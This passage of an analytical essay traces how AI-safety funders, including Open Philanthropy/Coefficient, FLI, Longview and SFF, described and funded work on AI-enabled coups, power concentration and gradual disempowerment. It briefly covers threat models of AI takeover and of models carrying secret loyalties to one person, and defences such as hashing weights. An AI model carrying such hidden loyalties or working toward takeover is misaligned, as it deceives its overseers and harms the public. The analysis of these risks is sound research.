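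Karnofsky's third category was "other risks", mainly job losses and inequality. He gave these lower priority because they would probably develop gradually and leave time to respond, would do less extreme damage, and already received more attention. Davidson also gave the time to respond as a reason for letting work on gradual disempowerment wait. But Karnofsky was writing about people losing their incomes, and did not connect this with losing their influence over governments, the step that makes Kulveit and colleagues' argument alarming.

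### Why misalignment got the programme

In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI, divided the subject into "strategic risks" and "misalignment risks". He discussed strategic risks first because he thought the effective altruism community, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, had given them less emphasis. These risks included arms races, preemptive wars and misuse. He said a government or company with a strong lead in AI might use it in ways that did not serve most people.

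He said that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". He thought the work needed people who understood geopolitics, machine learning and the history of technology, and no university department seemed to have them. Open Philanthropy was funding the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, talking to think tanks and government groups, and making a few experimental grants to see who did useful work.

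Misalignment was much easier to fund because computer science departments already had professors and students with the right skills, and a donor could pay them to work on a new problem. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to groups led by Stuart Russell in Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, had held a workshop, and was planning fellowships for doctoral students. It was also working closely with OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Dewey's excitement about that work suggests that he saw leading developers more as allies than as possible tyrants.

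This is good evidence against the idea that donors ignored misuse because they thought it unimportant. Suppose a donor worries equally about two dangers. Fifty professors could start work on the first next month, but the donor does not yet know what kind of expert to look for on the second. Most of the early money will go to the professors. A few years later, the donor will have experienced grantees, former students and a research agenda for the first danger and rather little for the second. New applications will then tend to be about the first danger, because people already work on it.

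*Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) describes a different difficulty. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the AI governance programme, often couldn't tell whether a policy would help or do harm. Tighter regulation in America and Europe, for example, might move AI development to states with lower safety standards. He hoped to repeat in AI the success of two foundations that had paid for research on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. The findings helped persuade American senators to create a programme that dismantled more than 7,600 warheads.

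He called this "sign uncertainty" and explained why it makes grants less attractive. If a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, it produces 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. If it also has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 10 units, at $100,000 each. Work on power seems especially exposed to this problem. For example, Hadshar later worried that some safeguards might only shift the danger.

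The main text of Muehlhauser's account mentions competition between great powers, but not a government using AI against its own citizens or a company using it against the state. However, he wrote the account to explain how he chose grants, not to list every danger.

### "Power imbalances" around 2023

Karnofsky returned to the subject in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, published on his personal blog, Cold Takes, in about 2023. He listed "power imbalances" second among six issues, after misaligned AI. The other four were what people use early AI systems for, how to treat new digital forms of life, which laws and norms will last, and whether to slow the process. He argued that if AI can pack hundreds of years of scientific progress into a few months, a country a few months ahead of its rivals could have technology hundreds of years ahead of theirs. He compared this to the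 time when a few small European states took over much of the world.

Karnofsky mostly asked who should have such power, whereas Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar later asked how to stop anyone from seizing it. One of Karnofsky's two firmest conclusions was that "good decision-makers" should make the key decisions. But he doubted that anyone could identify them, since people tend to trust those who resemble themselves, and how someone behaves now is weak evidence of what they would do with enormous power. He also opposed pushing the American government towards a national AI project, because he feared that the project would be careless and would provoke other governments into starting their own. His reasons did not include the concern about concentrated control raised in the coup report.

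He thought concern about power imbalances was "generally overrated compared to misaligned AI", although still very important. He was objecting to the common wish to help one's own side build powerful AI first, so it would be unfair to quote this as proof that a leading funder dismissed the risk of coups. He discussed authoritarian rule in an appendix and called it "a live risk" that one person or a small coalition could end up ruling the world. The appendix also describes a future in which the organisations that put everything into growth outcompete the rest, which resembles the economic part of the argument for gradual disempowerment.

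He still put misalignment first because it seemed likely by default, he saw promising ways to avoid it, and he thought people underrated it. He also thought the other issues deserved more attention than they were getting, and in a guide to his writing on Cold Takes he described many of them as very important but almost entirely neglected. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), a July 2023 interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he discussed how even aligned AI could be catastrophic. So a leading funder believed in 2023 that the field had paid too little attention to these issues, although his own organisation had been listing one of them for eight years.

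### The call for governance proposals, 2024

In July 2024 Julian Hazell (2024), in *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*, invited applications for AI governance work. He warned that AI might cause catastrophic harm within about 15 years, for instance if malicious people misused it or if humans lost control of it. In the first footnote to Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, staff spelled out three extreme risks:

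- misaligned AI systems permanently disempower humanity or make it extinct;
- AI helps to develop biological or other weapons of mass destruction, or develops them by itself;
- technology advances so fast that it disrupts global institutions, "the geopolitical balance of power" or other parts of society, perhaps irreversibly.

Neither the footnote nor the rest of the call mentions coups, dictators or company executives. The footnote uses "disempowerment" for something misaligned AI systems would cause, so it means AI takeover, not gradual disempowerment. The shift in the geopolitical balance comes closest to the subject, but it concerns which countries are strong, not who rules them.

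Staff wrote that their list of risks was incomplete, and a researcher who wanted to study coups could have applied. The call covered six areas: technical tools for governance, government policy, the policies of leading AI companies, international agreements, law, and strategic analysis. Strategic analysis included research on possible threats, so a study of how an executive might take over an army would have fitted there. But the researcher would have had to make the case for the subject from scratch. Staff told applicants that knowing the organisation's general outlook would improve their chances, and the readings they suggested were mostly about when powerful AI would arrive, how it might take over, and what rules AI companies should follow.

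By October 2024 the call had attracted more strong applications than staff could handle, and they raised the standard for going further, which also made it harder for newcomers. A busy reviewer probably finds it easier to approve a proposal on model testing, which needs little explanation, than one on coups. The call closed on January 25, 2026, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Request for Proposals*.

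Also in October 2024, Open Philanthropy published a guide to its staff's main writings on AI. The section on risks was largely about AI takeover. It singled out four of Karnofsky's blog pieces and series but left out the one on issues other than misalignment. The editors said they lacked space for everything. The guide also recommended a post by Ajeya Cotra, a senior member of staff, who argued that "aligned" should not mean "good", because perfect alignment only stops an AI from deliberately disregarding what its designers want. Worry about who the designers are starts from that idea. The guide mentions Davidson several times, mostly as an expert on how fast AI might develop.

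### Dictators abroad and executives at home, 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 essay, Berger and Oehlsen named three paths to catastrophe. The first was extreme misuse, and they gave two examples: designing biological weapons and "enabling authoritarian control", by which they meant authoritarian regimes using surveillance and personalised propaganda to entrench themselves. They also thought it very important for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI.

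The projects they described address some of the risks they listed more directly than others. Tests for AI that schemes against its developers, tests of AI's skill in biology, and security against model theft all clearly address listed dangers. None of the projects is specifically about surveillance, propaganda or the entrenchment of rulers, although general work on policy and forecasting might cover them.

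In October 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme Navigating Transformative AI, partly to correct the impression that the organisation opposed technology (*AI Program Update*, 2025). The dangers the update mentioned were misuse, accidents, loss of control and "drastic societal change". Open Philanthropy said that its core priorities had not changed and that it was not leaving any area of grantmaking, though it expected to broaden its scope over time.

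The clearest change came in *A personal letter on transformative AI*, which George Rosenfeld, Coefficient's deputy director for global catastrophic risks, wrote to his family and friends in April 2026. He listed three main risks that his team works to reduce: catastrophic misuse, "extreme concentration of power" and AI takeover. Concentration of power, previously an example of misuse, was now a separate risk. He mentioned coups by the chief executives of AI companies and "authoritarian lock-in by heads of state", on much the same reasoning as the coup report. He put job losses and institutions that cannot keep up in a separate list of "less doomsday" worries, much as Karnofsky had in his ranking ten years earlier.

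Rosenfeld's letter is fairly strong evidence that the team took the risk seriously, because he was a senior member describing the team's work and Coefficient chose to publish the letter in May. However, he wrote it for newcomers and was not setting a budget.

Berger's annual letter, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), came out two months before Rosenfeld's. He wrote that the organisation had no single theory of how to make AI go well and was backing a range of approaches. He regretted that Davidson, Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of its longest-serving thinkers on AI strategy, had left in 2025, but was glad that places such as Forethought could now host such work, sometimes with Coefficient's support. He also saw a growing need for staff who could turn outside research into a funding plan. Dewey had described a similar shortage in 2017, when there was hardly any such research.

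| Year | Document | Words about power | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy's first report | "social control" | Opening summary; misuse also has its own heading |
| 2016 | Karnofsky's case for the cause | "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions" | First of three list items |
| 2017 | Dewey's talk | "a government or company gains a really strong advantage" | Under a heading, "Strategic Risks" |
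| 2020 | Muehlhauser's account of grants | "great power technology competition" | Example inside a list item |
| About 2023 | Karnofsky on Cold Takes | "Power imbalances" | Heading, second of six |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy's governance call | "geopolitical balance of power" | Footnote |
| 2025 | Berger and Oehlsen's essay | "enabling authoritarian control" | Example in the first of three list items |
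| 2026 | Rosenfeld's letter | "Extreme concentration of power" | Second of three list items |

### Whose power?

Rival states appear most consistently in these strategies, from military competition in the 2015 report to authoritarian countries in the 2025 essay. But measures against foreign dictators can make the concentration of power at home worse. A donor who fears those dictators might fund a campaign to give the American government first use of the best AI, while a donor who fears an ambitious American president might fund efforts to stop it. Both could honestly describe their grants as work against authoritarian control.

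Warnings about the US government are harder to find. The early papers refer to "governments" and "authoritarians", and Rosenfeld to "heads of state", without specifying a country. One reason may be that Berger and Oehlsen wanted AI safety work to keep the support of both American parties. A warning about the White House is much more likely to lose one party's support than a warning about foreign regimes.

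Berger came closer to the question in September 2026, when a journalist suggested to him that American democracy might be falling apart and that donors like him were not investing in it. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient did spend money on this, and that it didn't spend more partly because the problem was "not as neglected" as others. This is consistent with Davidson's claim that AI-enabled coups are neglected, since many of the groups that defend elections and courts may not be working on whose orders a robot army should follow. Berger's answer shows that Coefficient could care a good deal about democracy and still leave most of the work to others.

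Donors only gradually added AI companies to their lists of risks. The 2015 report mentions only "other organizations", and Dewey's talk has one sentence about a company with a strong lead. The 2024 call mentions companies mainly as bodies that should adopt safety rules. No list before 2026 includes a coup by a chief executive.

The donors' published strategies never gave gradual loss of influence its own heading. Steinhardt warned about it in 2015, and Karnofsky gave gradual economic change a lower priority in 2016. It next came up in 2025, and only briefly, when Berger and Oehlsen wrote that people may "hand over critical decisions faster than we can safely manage". They listed this under loss of control of AI agents. A donor who thinks of it that way will probably fund better control of AI systems, which would do little if the systems already obeyed people.

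### How far to trust the documents

These papers differ in purpose, so a change in wording between two of them may reflect only a change of audience. A call for proposals lists what staff want to receive, a blog post can cover anything, and a letter to relatives has to interest them. Open Philanthropy said in its 2024 guide that it had no "institutional view" on AI, because its staff often disagreed. Karnofsky called his 2016 views fairly but not perfectly representative of his colleagues'. The change from "power imbalances" to "extreme concentration of power" therefore partly reflects a change of author.

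Staff also knew things they did not publish. Muehlhauser complained in *lukeprog's quick takes* that outsiders increasingly misunderstood what his team funded and why. He credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to people who had worked for years mostly behind the scenes. If that is true of power concentration too, Coefficient may have discussed it seriously well before Rosenfeld wrote to his family. A donor that feared a power grab by its own government would also have good reason to keep quiet, so its published strategy might look the same as that of a donor that had never considered one.

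## Calls for proposals on power concentration and the projects they funded

Donors that invite proposals for preventing a power grab have to describe the danger publicly, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did in July 2024 and Longview Philanthropy did in 2026. FLI wrote mostly about companies and governments growing too powerful, and most of the projects it described could have gotten funding from a foundation with no particular interest in AI catastrophe. Longview wrote about a small group gaining control over everyone else, and asked applicants to address only that risk.

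### What FLI asked for in 2024

By the end of July 2024, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was reviewing the first applications to a programme worth up to $4 million. It planned to start a second review on September 15, according to its newsletter issue *New $4 million grants program!*, but later moved the date to October 31. It expected to give academics and nonprofits $100,000 to $500,000 per project. The programme was large for FLI, which spent $8.4 million on grantmaking in all of 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). Two calls it had opened in February 2024, on AI for development goals and on global institutions to govern AI, paid each winner $15,000.

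The Future of Life Institute (FLI) defined power broadly. It could mean owning a decisive share of the world's money, labour or materials, or at least being able to exploit them. It could also mean controlling what people see and hear, or having firm control of political authority. FLI feared that AI would put all of these in the same few hands, and described two ways this could happen. A government might use AI to watch its citizens and manipulate online debate until democracy collapsed. Or AI companies might become monopolies with more power than elected governments, while whole industries came to depend on them. In both cases most people would end up "economically irrelevant and politically impotent". FLI also described an AI takeover, with no human in charge. It didn't discuss armies or coups, or how a small group would get past the people who might refuse to help it.

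Most of the thirteen topics FLI suggested were about sharing AI and its benefits. Applicants could design AI systems under public control, or AI assistants loyal to their users as a counterweight to companies. They could also study new ways to redistribute income, better methods for finding out what the public wants, or legal action against abuses of power in the AI sector. FLI doubted that open-source AI would be enough to spread power, because the largest technology companies had become very powerful even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives. It also thought open releases often help whoever already has the most resources. It therefore asked for research on when openness had spread power and on how to release models safely.

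FLI also told applicants that it would probably reject projects that dismissed the rapid growth of AI's abilities or the need for safety, or that treated wide access to AI as the same as democracy. The same applied to projects that would transfer power to AI systems, even decentralised ones, or that only repeated existing measures against concentration. FLI would have rejected a standard antitrust campaign unless the applicant could show what AI had changed. These exclusions separated the programme from ordinary technology policy more clearly than its topics did. But they mostly tested an applicant's view of AI, and a project could pass them all without having anything to do with a permanent loss of democracy.

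Each applicant had to explain, in at most 200 words, what the project would do about AI-enabled power concentration. An organisation with a suitable project already under way could probably do this without changing the project. FLI was also willing to give general support to organisations already working on the subject. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a panel ranked them.

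### Where the money went

FLI funded 13 projects and published notices of the awards in July 2025. It described nine of them.

Two of the projects were for journalism. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock, planned articles on how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and military systems. CalMatters and The Markup, two American newsrooms, proposed to investigate who controls AI development and to extend their Digital Democracy tools to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. Such tracking comes close to the "existing mechanisms" that FLI had said it would probably not fund, although checking a new industry's influence requires knowing whom it pays.

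By far the largest award went to OpenMined, which builds software for using data without handing it over. The Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation* (2025) gives the sum as $1,661,750, more than three times the top of the expected range. Even if FLI gave out the full $4 million, OpenMined received over 41% of it. The project is a prototype of a market for data. A newspaper that finds an AI company copying its archive can sue or block access, but it has no easy way to sell the use of the archive while keeping control of it. With OpenMined's system, the archive would stay on the newspaper's computers, which would process the AI company's queries, and the company would pay for each answer. This would give newspapers, laboratories and websites some bargaining power.

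This could reduce the wealth and influence of AI companies, but it would do very little about a president with a robot army. Donors outside AI safety would also support this kind of work. The Sloan Foundation's *Open Collective Foundation* (2021) records $648,000 for OpenMined's privacy tools under a programme on the economics of science. Andrew Trask led the work on both grants.

The Institute for Security and Technology, working with the Institute for Law & AI, planned to advise American agencies on when national security should affect antitrust cases about AI. For example, two leading AI companies that wanted to merge might argue that the country needs a single champion to stay ahead of China. An agency with no agreed way to weigh that argument may accept it too easily. This competition policy work also bears on coups, because Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want armies to buy AI from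 several suppliers, and mergers could leave too few to choose from.

Two technical projects dealt with misuse. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, would simulate social settings, such as online debate before an election, to test defences against AI-powered manipulation. The Center for AI Safety would write its own call for proposals for research on safeguards that survive tampering. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, which gives companies and governments a good reason to keep the best models closed. If the safeguards held, more people could safely have powerful AI. This award therefore addresses power concentration indirectly, and a programme on AI misuse could have made the same grant without mentioning power.

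The other three described projects are closer to the dangers that worry Davidson and his co-authors. Two of them are mainly about autocratic capture. One team, apparently at the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, would build an index of how far AI helps rulers to concentrate power in mature democracies as well as dictatorships. Keir Reid, who leads the team, also co-wrote *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025), which is about face recognition, automated removal of social media posts and predictive policing. Another team, apparently Project Libertas, would review laws on mass surveillance and research on emergency powers to find the most likely routes to concentrated power.

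Formation Research planned to forecast "lock-in", a power structure becoming fixed for a very long time, and to build tests of how much an AI system adds to that risk. Its project description fits the idea of permanent control better than any of the others. The Future of Life Institute's *Formation Research* lists the grant as $80,300, about a twentieth of what OpenMined received.

FLI published no description of the remaining four awards, so the recipients' other work is the best guide to them:

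- The Collective Intelligence Project had already received $150,000 for public assemblies on how to govern AI, as the Future of Life Institute's *Collective Intelligence Project* (2023) records.
- The Centre for Collective Intelligence Design combines human and machine intelligence to work on social problems. It belongs to the British charity Nesta, according to RUSI's *Kathy Peach*, a profile of its director.
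- Convergence Analysis had advised on an American reporting rule for powerful AI models and published a popular book on AI, according to its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*.
- The Peace Research and Education Program, where Marine Ragnet leads the work, received $350,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025).

None of the nine described projects is specifically about a coup or a gradual loss of human influence. The review of emergency powers could end up covering coups, and the *Bulletin* could find something relevant to them in its reporting on military AI. Lock-in could come about through a gradual loss of influence, and the two groups that work on collective intelligence may be trying to give ordinary people more say. Six of the nine would fit an ordinary programme on AI misuse, competition or corporate accountability: the two journalism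 projects, OpenMined, the antitrust project, Mila and the Center for AI Safety. The surveillance review might suit a civil liberties foundation.

This makes the strict count broader than it looks. It includes all 13 awards because they came from a programme on power concentration. Counting only described projects that clearly concern extreme and lasting control would reduce it to three. A donor's label isn't enough to show which problem a grant addresses, because other foundations use almost the same words about different problems. In November 2025, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave the AI Now Institute $367,500 for research on "unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry" (Ford Foundation, *General support for research on diagnosing the harms*, 2025).

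FLI asked for work on economic power and got it, so it would be unfair to say it missed its target. Economic competition also affects political power, because a chief executive whose company has strong rivals is in a worse position to take over a state. FLI may have seen no need to cover weapons in this programme because it was already campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

FLI set its last round of review for October 31, 2024, and both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI-enabled coups* came out in 2025, so neither paper can have prompted the call, and applicants could not have built on the published versions. FLI could choose only among the projects that people proposed, and in 2024 few people had a worked-out account of an AI-enabled coup to base a project on. The lack of coup projects is therefore weak evidence about what FLI was willing to fund.

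### Longview's call in 2026

Longview stopped accepting applications to its call for proposals on extreme power concentration on July 2, 2026. It told applicants not to fixate on what AI could do in "mid-2026", so it probably opened the call only weeks or a few months before the deadline. *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, a programme officer's announcement of the call, says the problem might be among the most important and neglected in the world.

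Longview Philanthropy described three ways a small group could gain lasting control, nearly the same ones Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had identified a year earlier. AI could replace the people who might refuse an order, which Longview called "coalition substitution and institutional capture". A few people could keep the best AI for themselves. Or a model could have a "singular loyalty" to one person or small group, openly or in secret. If ministries, banks and courts all used a model secretly loyal to one man, it might delay his rival's permit by a week, or recommend his friend for a post when the candidates were close. Nobody would notice any single decision, but millions of them could gradually make him much more powerful.

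Longview thought hard-to-reverse steps in this direction could plausibly happen within five years, though it said it had no detailed forecasts. Like Hadshar, it thought the result might last, because a global regime with advanced AI could become resistant to things that can end authoritarian rule, such as a leader's death, foreign intervention or a rebellion.

It chose twelve priority areas. Only four have a fairly close counterpart among the nine projects that FLI described.

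| Longview's priority area | Example of the work it wanted | Closest described FLI project |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research | Studies of how power could be seized; institutions that divide control | Formation Research on lock-in |
| Situation monitoring | Watching for secret deals between governments and AI companies | *Bulletin* and CalMatters investigations |
| AI integrity and secret loyalties | Ways to detect or prevent hidden loyalties | None |
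| Frontier company policies | Red lines on what companies supply to governments | None |
| Law-following AI | Rules for orders that a court might later strike down | None |
| Oversight of AI in government | Keeping the logs of AI agents as official records | None |
| Autonomous weapons | Chains of command that avoid central control | None |
| Mass surveillance | Model laws; disclosure of data that governments buy | Review of surveillance laws |
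| Political economy | Taxation and redistribution if AI replaces workers | None |
| AI tools for citizens | Tests of AI's accuracy; tools for public deliberation | Mila on manipulation |
| Compute in democracies | Research on where AI computing power is located | None |
| Field-building | Training programmes, conferences and books | None |

Five of the areas with no counterpart are about who commands AI systems inside companies, ministries and armies. One of Longview's ideas for AI integrity is to "hash" a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This means calculating a short code from the weights that changes if even one number is altered. An auditor who has checked a model could store its code in an independent registry. An army that buys the model could then calculate the code again, and a mismatch would show that somebody had altered the model after the audit. This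 would not reveal a loyalty that was already in the model and that the auditor missed, so Longview also suggested secure logs of the training data and limits on who can change it. It warned that a government could use such measures to control how companies train their models.

Longview was just as open about the difficulties of AI that follows the law. An officer might give an AI system an order that looks valid and comes with a legal justification, but that the system predicts a court would reject. Obeying would make the system a poor check on the officer, while refusing would make the army depend on its prediction of how judges would rule. Longview offered to fund work on this problem without claiming to know the answer.

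Longview required proposals to be "targeted", a rule FLI did not have. Longview's applicants had to focus on extreme power concentration caused by AI, not on "adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities" or technology policy in general. OpenMined's data market would probably have failed to meet this requirement, as would most of the other projects that fit ordinary programmes. On weapons, Longview wanted work on future systems with much more autonomy, and was less interested in current arguments about humanitarian law and human control. On government, it planned to focus on democracies because it thought outsiders had little chance of changing how dictatorships use AI.

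The rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because some of the best proposals, such as tests for secret loyalties, would also count as AI safety. Longview allowed defences that aren't specific to AI, since courts and legislatures check many kinds of power. Its compute area is partly about keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian rivals, which concerns the balance between countries more than who rules them. But Longview wanted that computing power spread among allied democracies, which would make it harder for one government to dominate the rest.

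Longview also ruled out partisan proposals and any aimed at influencing elections. American charities can't legally support candidates, so it had little choice about part of this. But the rule excludes helping voters remove a president who is escaping the courts, which is one of the more direct responses. The projects that remain, such as better procurement rules and stronger inspectors, depend on officials being willing to adopt them. Longview asked applicants to show that they understood how their work might become politicised or backfire.

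Longview expected typical grants to run for 6 to 18 months at $100,000 to $2 million a year, with larger renewals for projects that did well. It did not publish a total budget. One typical grant in each area would cost between $1.2 million and $24 million a year, so the programme's size is very uncertain. Longview had listed no awards by late November 2026, almost five months after the deadline. It may still have been choosing projects, or it may have preferred not to name people who work on such a sensitive subject. Until it announces some grants, the call is evidence of what Longview wanted to fund, but not of how much it has paid.

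Longview offered separate career funding to people who wanted to move into the field. The funding would typically last about three months and could pay a stipend or buy a professor out of teaching. Longview hoped to attract former intelligence officers, lawyers, economists and investigative journalists as well as AI researchers. Dewey had said in 2017 that no university department seemed to train people for this kind of work. Nine years later, Longview was offering to pay people from a dozen professions to retrain, so there was probably still a shortage of trained people.

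### Foresight and the general foundations

The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, took applications until October 31, 2026 for work on how people and AI systems can coordinate. In its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, the institute said it wanted to avoid handing all power to "a single model, lab, or government". One of the call's three areas, cooperation among many AI agents, includes ways for agents to monitor one another so that no central authority has to oversee them all. Another is insurance for AI risks, which would give someone other than AI companies and governments a reason to assess those risks. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. Review takes about three months, so decisions are likely in early 2027.

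The remaining area, "Human Empowerment", comes closest to gradual disempowerment. Foresight thinks human control is worth keeping when it improves results, when people have a right to it even if the results are worse, and when giving it up would be irreversible. In other cases, it thinks insisting on control may waste the benefits of AI or create "oversight theatre", in which people appear to be in charge but are not. It wants evidence and practical rules for telling these cases apart.

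Such rules would be useful, but they could fail to address the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A tax office might make 40 kinds of decision. Each year, its managers hand over to AI two kinds that AI makes better, where nobody has a special right to a human decision and the office could easily reverse the change. After 20 years, people make none of the decisions, and the staff who knew how to make them have left, so the office can no longer go back even though every step followed the rules. A good rule would have to take into account how much control people have already given up, as well as the next decision. Foresight asked for ways to measure what people lose by insisting on control, and it would make sense to measure what they lose by giving it up too.

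General foundations have begun to fund related work, with larger sums. Humanity AI, a fund shared by several of them, gave $8 million to 12 organisations and set aside $10 million for an open call, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Its subjects include democratic institutions, workers' rights, journalism and education. The fund is not dedicated to power concentration, but it might support a study of how courts could restrain a government that runs on AI. Within AI safety, applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's general round can ask for a separate evaluation under its freedom and fairness tracks. Forethought, also in AI safety, has offered support to people starting projects.

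### From monopolies to seizing the state

In 2024, FLI worried that people and institutions that were already powerful would gain more power. Its newsletter that summer quoted a complaint about AI being used to "further concentrate power within a handful of billionaires". FLI was also concerned about governments, and its first example of what might go wrong was tyranny through surveillance. But it mostly worried that the state might abuse its citizens or lose out to companies, while Longview worried that a small group might capture the state and asked who would still be able to stop them.

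FLI therefore invited applicants to try to spread wealth, data and access to AI more widely, while Longview wanted people to find hidden loyalties, divide the command of weapons and decide what an AI system should do with an unlawful order. FLI's remedies would not necessarily stop a country from buying an army of drones that obeys one man, and Longview's plans for the army and the ministries would not necessarily stop a few companies from coming to own most of the economy. Longview's area on political economy does cover part of that second danger.

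The calls came from different donors, so the two papers published in the two years between them may not explain all the differences. FLI has campaigned against the AI companies' race for years, and might have written about monopolies again in 2026. The mechanisms in Longview's call are better evidence that the papers influenced it, because they follow the coup report closely. The call's warning that governments could come to live off AI income and lose touch with their citizens also resembles Kulveit and colleagues' argument about tax and the coup report's comparison with oil states.

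Gradual disempowerment is a minor topic in all three calls. One of FLI's thirteen suggestions was work on human agency "in a world of unvalued labour". Longview included job losses and the loss of tax revenue from workers because they make despotism more likely, so a project about a future in which nobody rules would have had to show how it was relevant to a small group taking control. Foresight gave the subject its own section but said projects in it would get some of its smaller grants. If those are around $30,000 each, OpenMined's award would cover 55 of them.

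## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's freedom and fairness tracks

The Future of Life Institute and Longview each named a problem and invited projects on it. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) instead recruited two small panels of evaluators, one for freedom and one for fairness, and Jaan Tallinn let each panel direct some of his money. A year later the freedom panel directed 41% of SFF's annual round. The panel could fund any applicant, and its largest award went to an organisation best known for its work on misalignment, so the 41% does not measure spending on preventing tyranny.

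### How the S-Process divides the money

An applicant first needs a Speculation Grant, an early payment that any one of several trusted "speculators" can approve. The grant guarantees that every recommender will at least skim the application. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one. Speculators don't specialise by track, so a proposal about dictatorship usually has to convince a generalist before any freedom recommender is obliged to look at it.

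The recommenders then read the applications, interview applicants if they want to, and meet three or four times for three hours. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI and was a freedom recommender that year, explained how the money is then allocated. Tallinn and any other funders decide how much money each recommender will direct. The recommenders then take turns until the money runs out. At each turn, $1,000 of a recommender's money goes to the application where that recommender thinks it would do the most good, given what everyone has already contributed.

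Suppose a round has two recommenders, Ana and Ben, and two applicants, an institute that studies coups and a laboratory that tests AI models. To keep the arithmetic short, each turn is worth $50,000. Ana and Ben rate the value of the next $50,000 like this:

| Applicant already has | Ana on the institute | Ana on the laboratory | Ben on the institute | Ben on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
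| $0 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| $50,000 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| $100,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Tallinn trusts Ana a little more, so he lets her direct $150,000 and Ben $100,000. Ana gives her first $50,000 to the institute, and Ben gives his to the laboratory. On her second turn, Ana would have chosen the laboratory if it still had nothing, because she rates its first $50,000 at 7. But Ben has already provided that money, and she rates the laboratory's next $50,000 at only 4, so she gives to the institute again, which she rates at 5. Ben gives the laboratory another $50,000. On her last turn, Ana rates the institute at 3 and the laboratory at 2, so she gives to the institute. The institute ends up with $150,000 and the laboratory with $100,000.

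Ben thought little of the institute, but it still got the larger grant. SFF intends this kind of result, since it would rather fund what excites one recommender than what all of them mildly like. In 2025, for example, the freedom panel directed $30,000 to a company called Zig Zag Technology, although at least one recommender wanted to publicly disown the award.

Ana gave the laboratory nothing, even though she thought well of it. A small sum from one recommender may only mean that someone else funded the group first, so these sums don't reliably show how much each recommender values it. The result also depends on how much Tallinn trusts each person. If he had given Ana $100,000 and Ben $150,000, the institute would have received $100,000 and the laboratory $150,000, even with everyone's opinions of both unchanged.

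In 2024 and 2025 SFF also used a simulated recommender, which averages everyone's ratings. If Tallinn had given it another $50,000 after the last turn, the money would have gone to the laboratory, whose next $50,000 had an average rating of 3.5. The institute's average rating had already fallen to 2 before Ana's last gift. Tallinn can also fund things the process did not endorse.

### Two panels for two values

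SFF opened the tracks, with applications due on July 1, 2024, at about the time FLI was preparing its call and months before the main papers on coups and gradual disempowerment came out. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) described a free society as one where people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. SFF warned that AI could concentrate authority in governments, companies or elsewhere and "perpetuate tyranny".

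SFF asked for three kinds of work on freedom. The first was protecting free speech, including work on the problem that people may be free to speak but never get anyone's attention. The second was protecting privacy, private property and freedom of association. The third was preserving self-governing territories, so that people could try out different rules for technology as long as they respected human rights and did not harm their neighbours.

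SFF called a society fair if it doesn't let morally arbitrary facts about people determine their chances in life when this can be avoided. It feared that AI would concentrate wealth and power in a privileged few and leave everyone else with the risks. The fairness track therefore invited work on resisting monopolies in advanced AI, empowering most of the world's population, and preventing abuses of power that arise from discrimination. SFF also wanted a wider range of people to govern AI, have access to it, and benefit from it.

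The fairness track was closer to FLI's call, with its concern about monopolies and exclusion, and the freedom track was closer to the call Longview issued two years later. But SFF did not mention coups, robot armies or secret loyalties. Its freedom goals were mostly civil liberties, and preserving separate territories would do little to affect who rules each one. Research on dividing command of military drones would have fitted SFF's warning about tyranny better than any of its three goals.

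SFF separated the tracks because it thought that, in the current political climate, either the left or the right ends up championing certain values, which makes them hard to represent through bipartisan consensus even if everyone would benefit. With separate tracks, strong supporters of each value could apply and have their work judged by people who shared it. SFF added that neither track was for left-wing or right-wing causes in general. SFF tried to give both sides a panel, while Longview later addressed the same difficulty by excluding partisan proposals.

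SFF also argued that how much people value freedom and fairness will affect how they develop AI, so promoting these values would help reduce future risks to humanity. This made the scope of the tracks very broad, because a recommender could easily reverse the argument and say that work on misalignment protects freedom, since an AI takeover would end everyone's freedom. By that reasoning, almost any AI safety grant would fit the track.

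Each of SFF's special panels had three recommenders and the Main Track had six, but all of them could fund any eligible application. SFF asked the freedom recommenders to review every application and pay particular attention to those flagged for their track. A "Freedom" grant is therefore one that the freedom recommenders chose, and the work it funds may not be about freedom.

### What each panel directed

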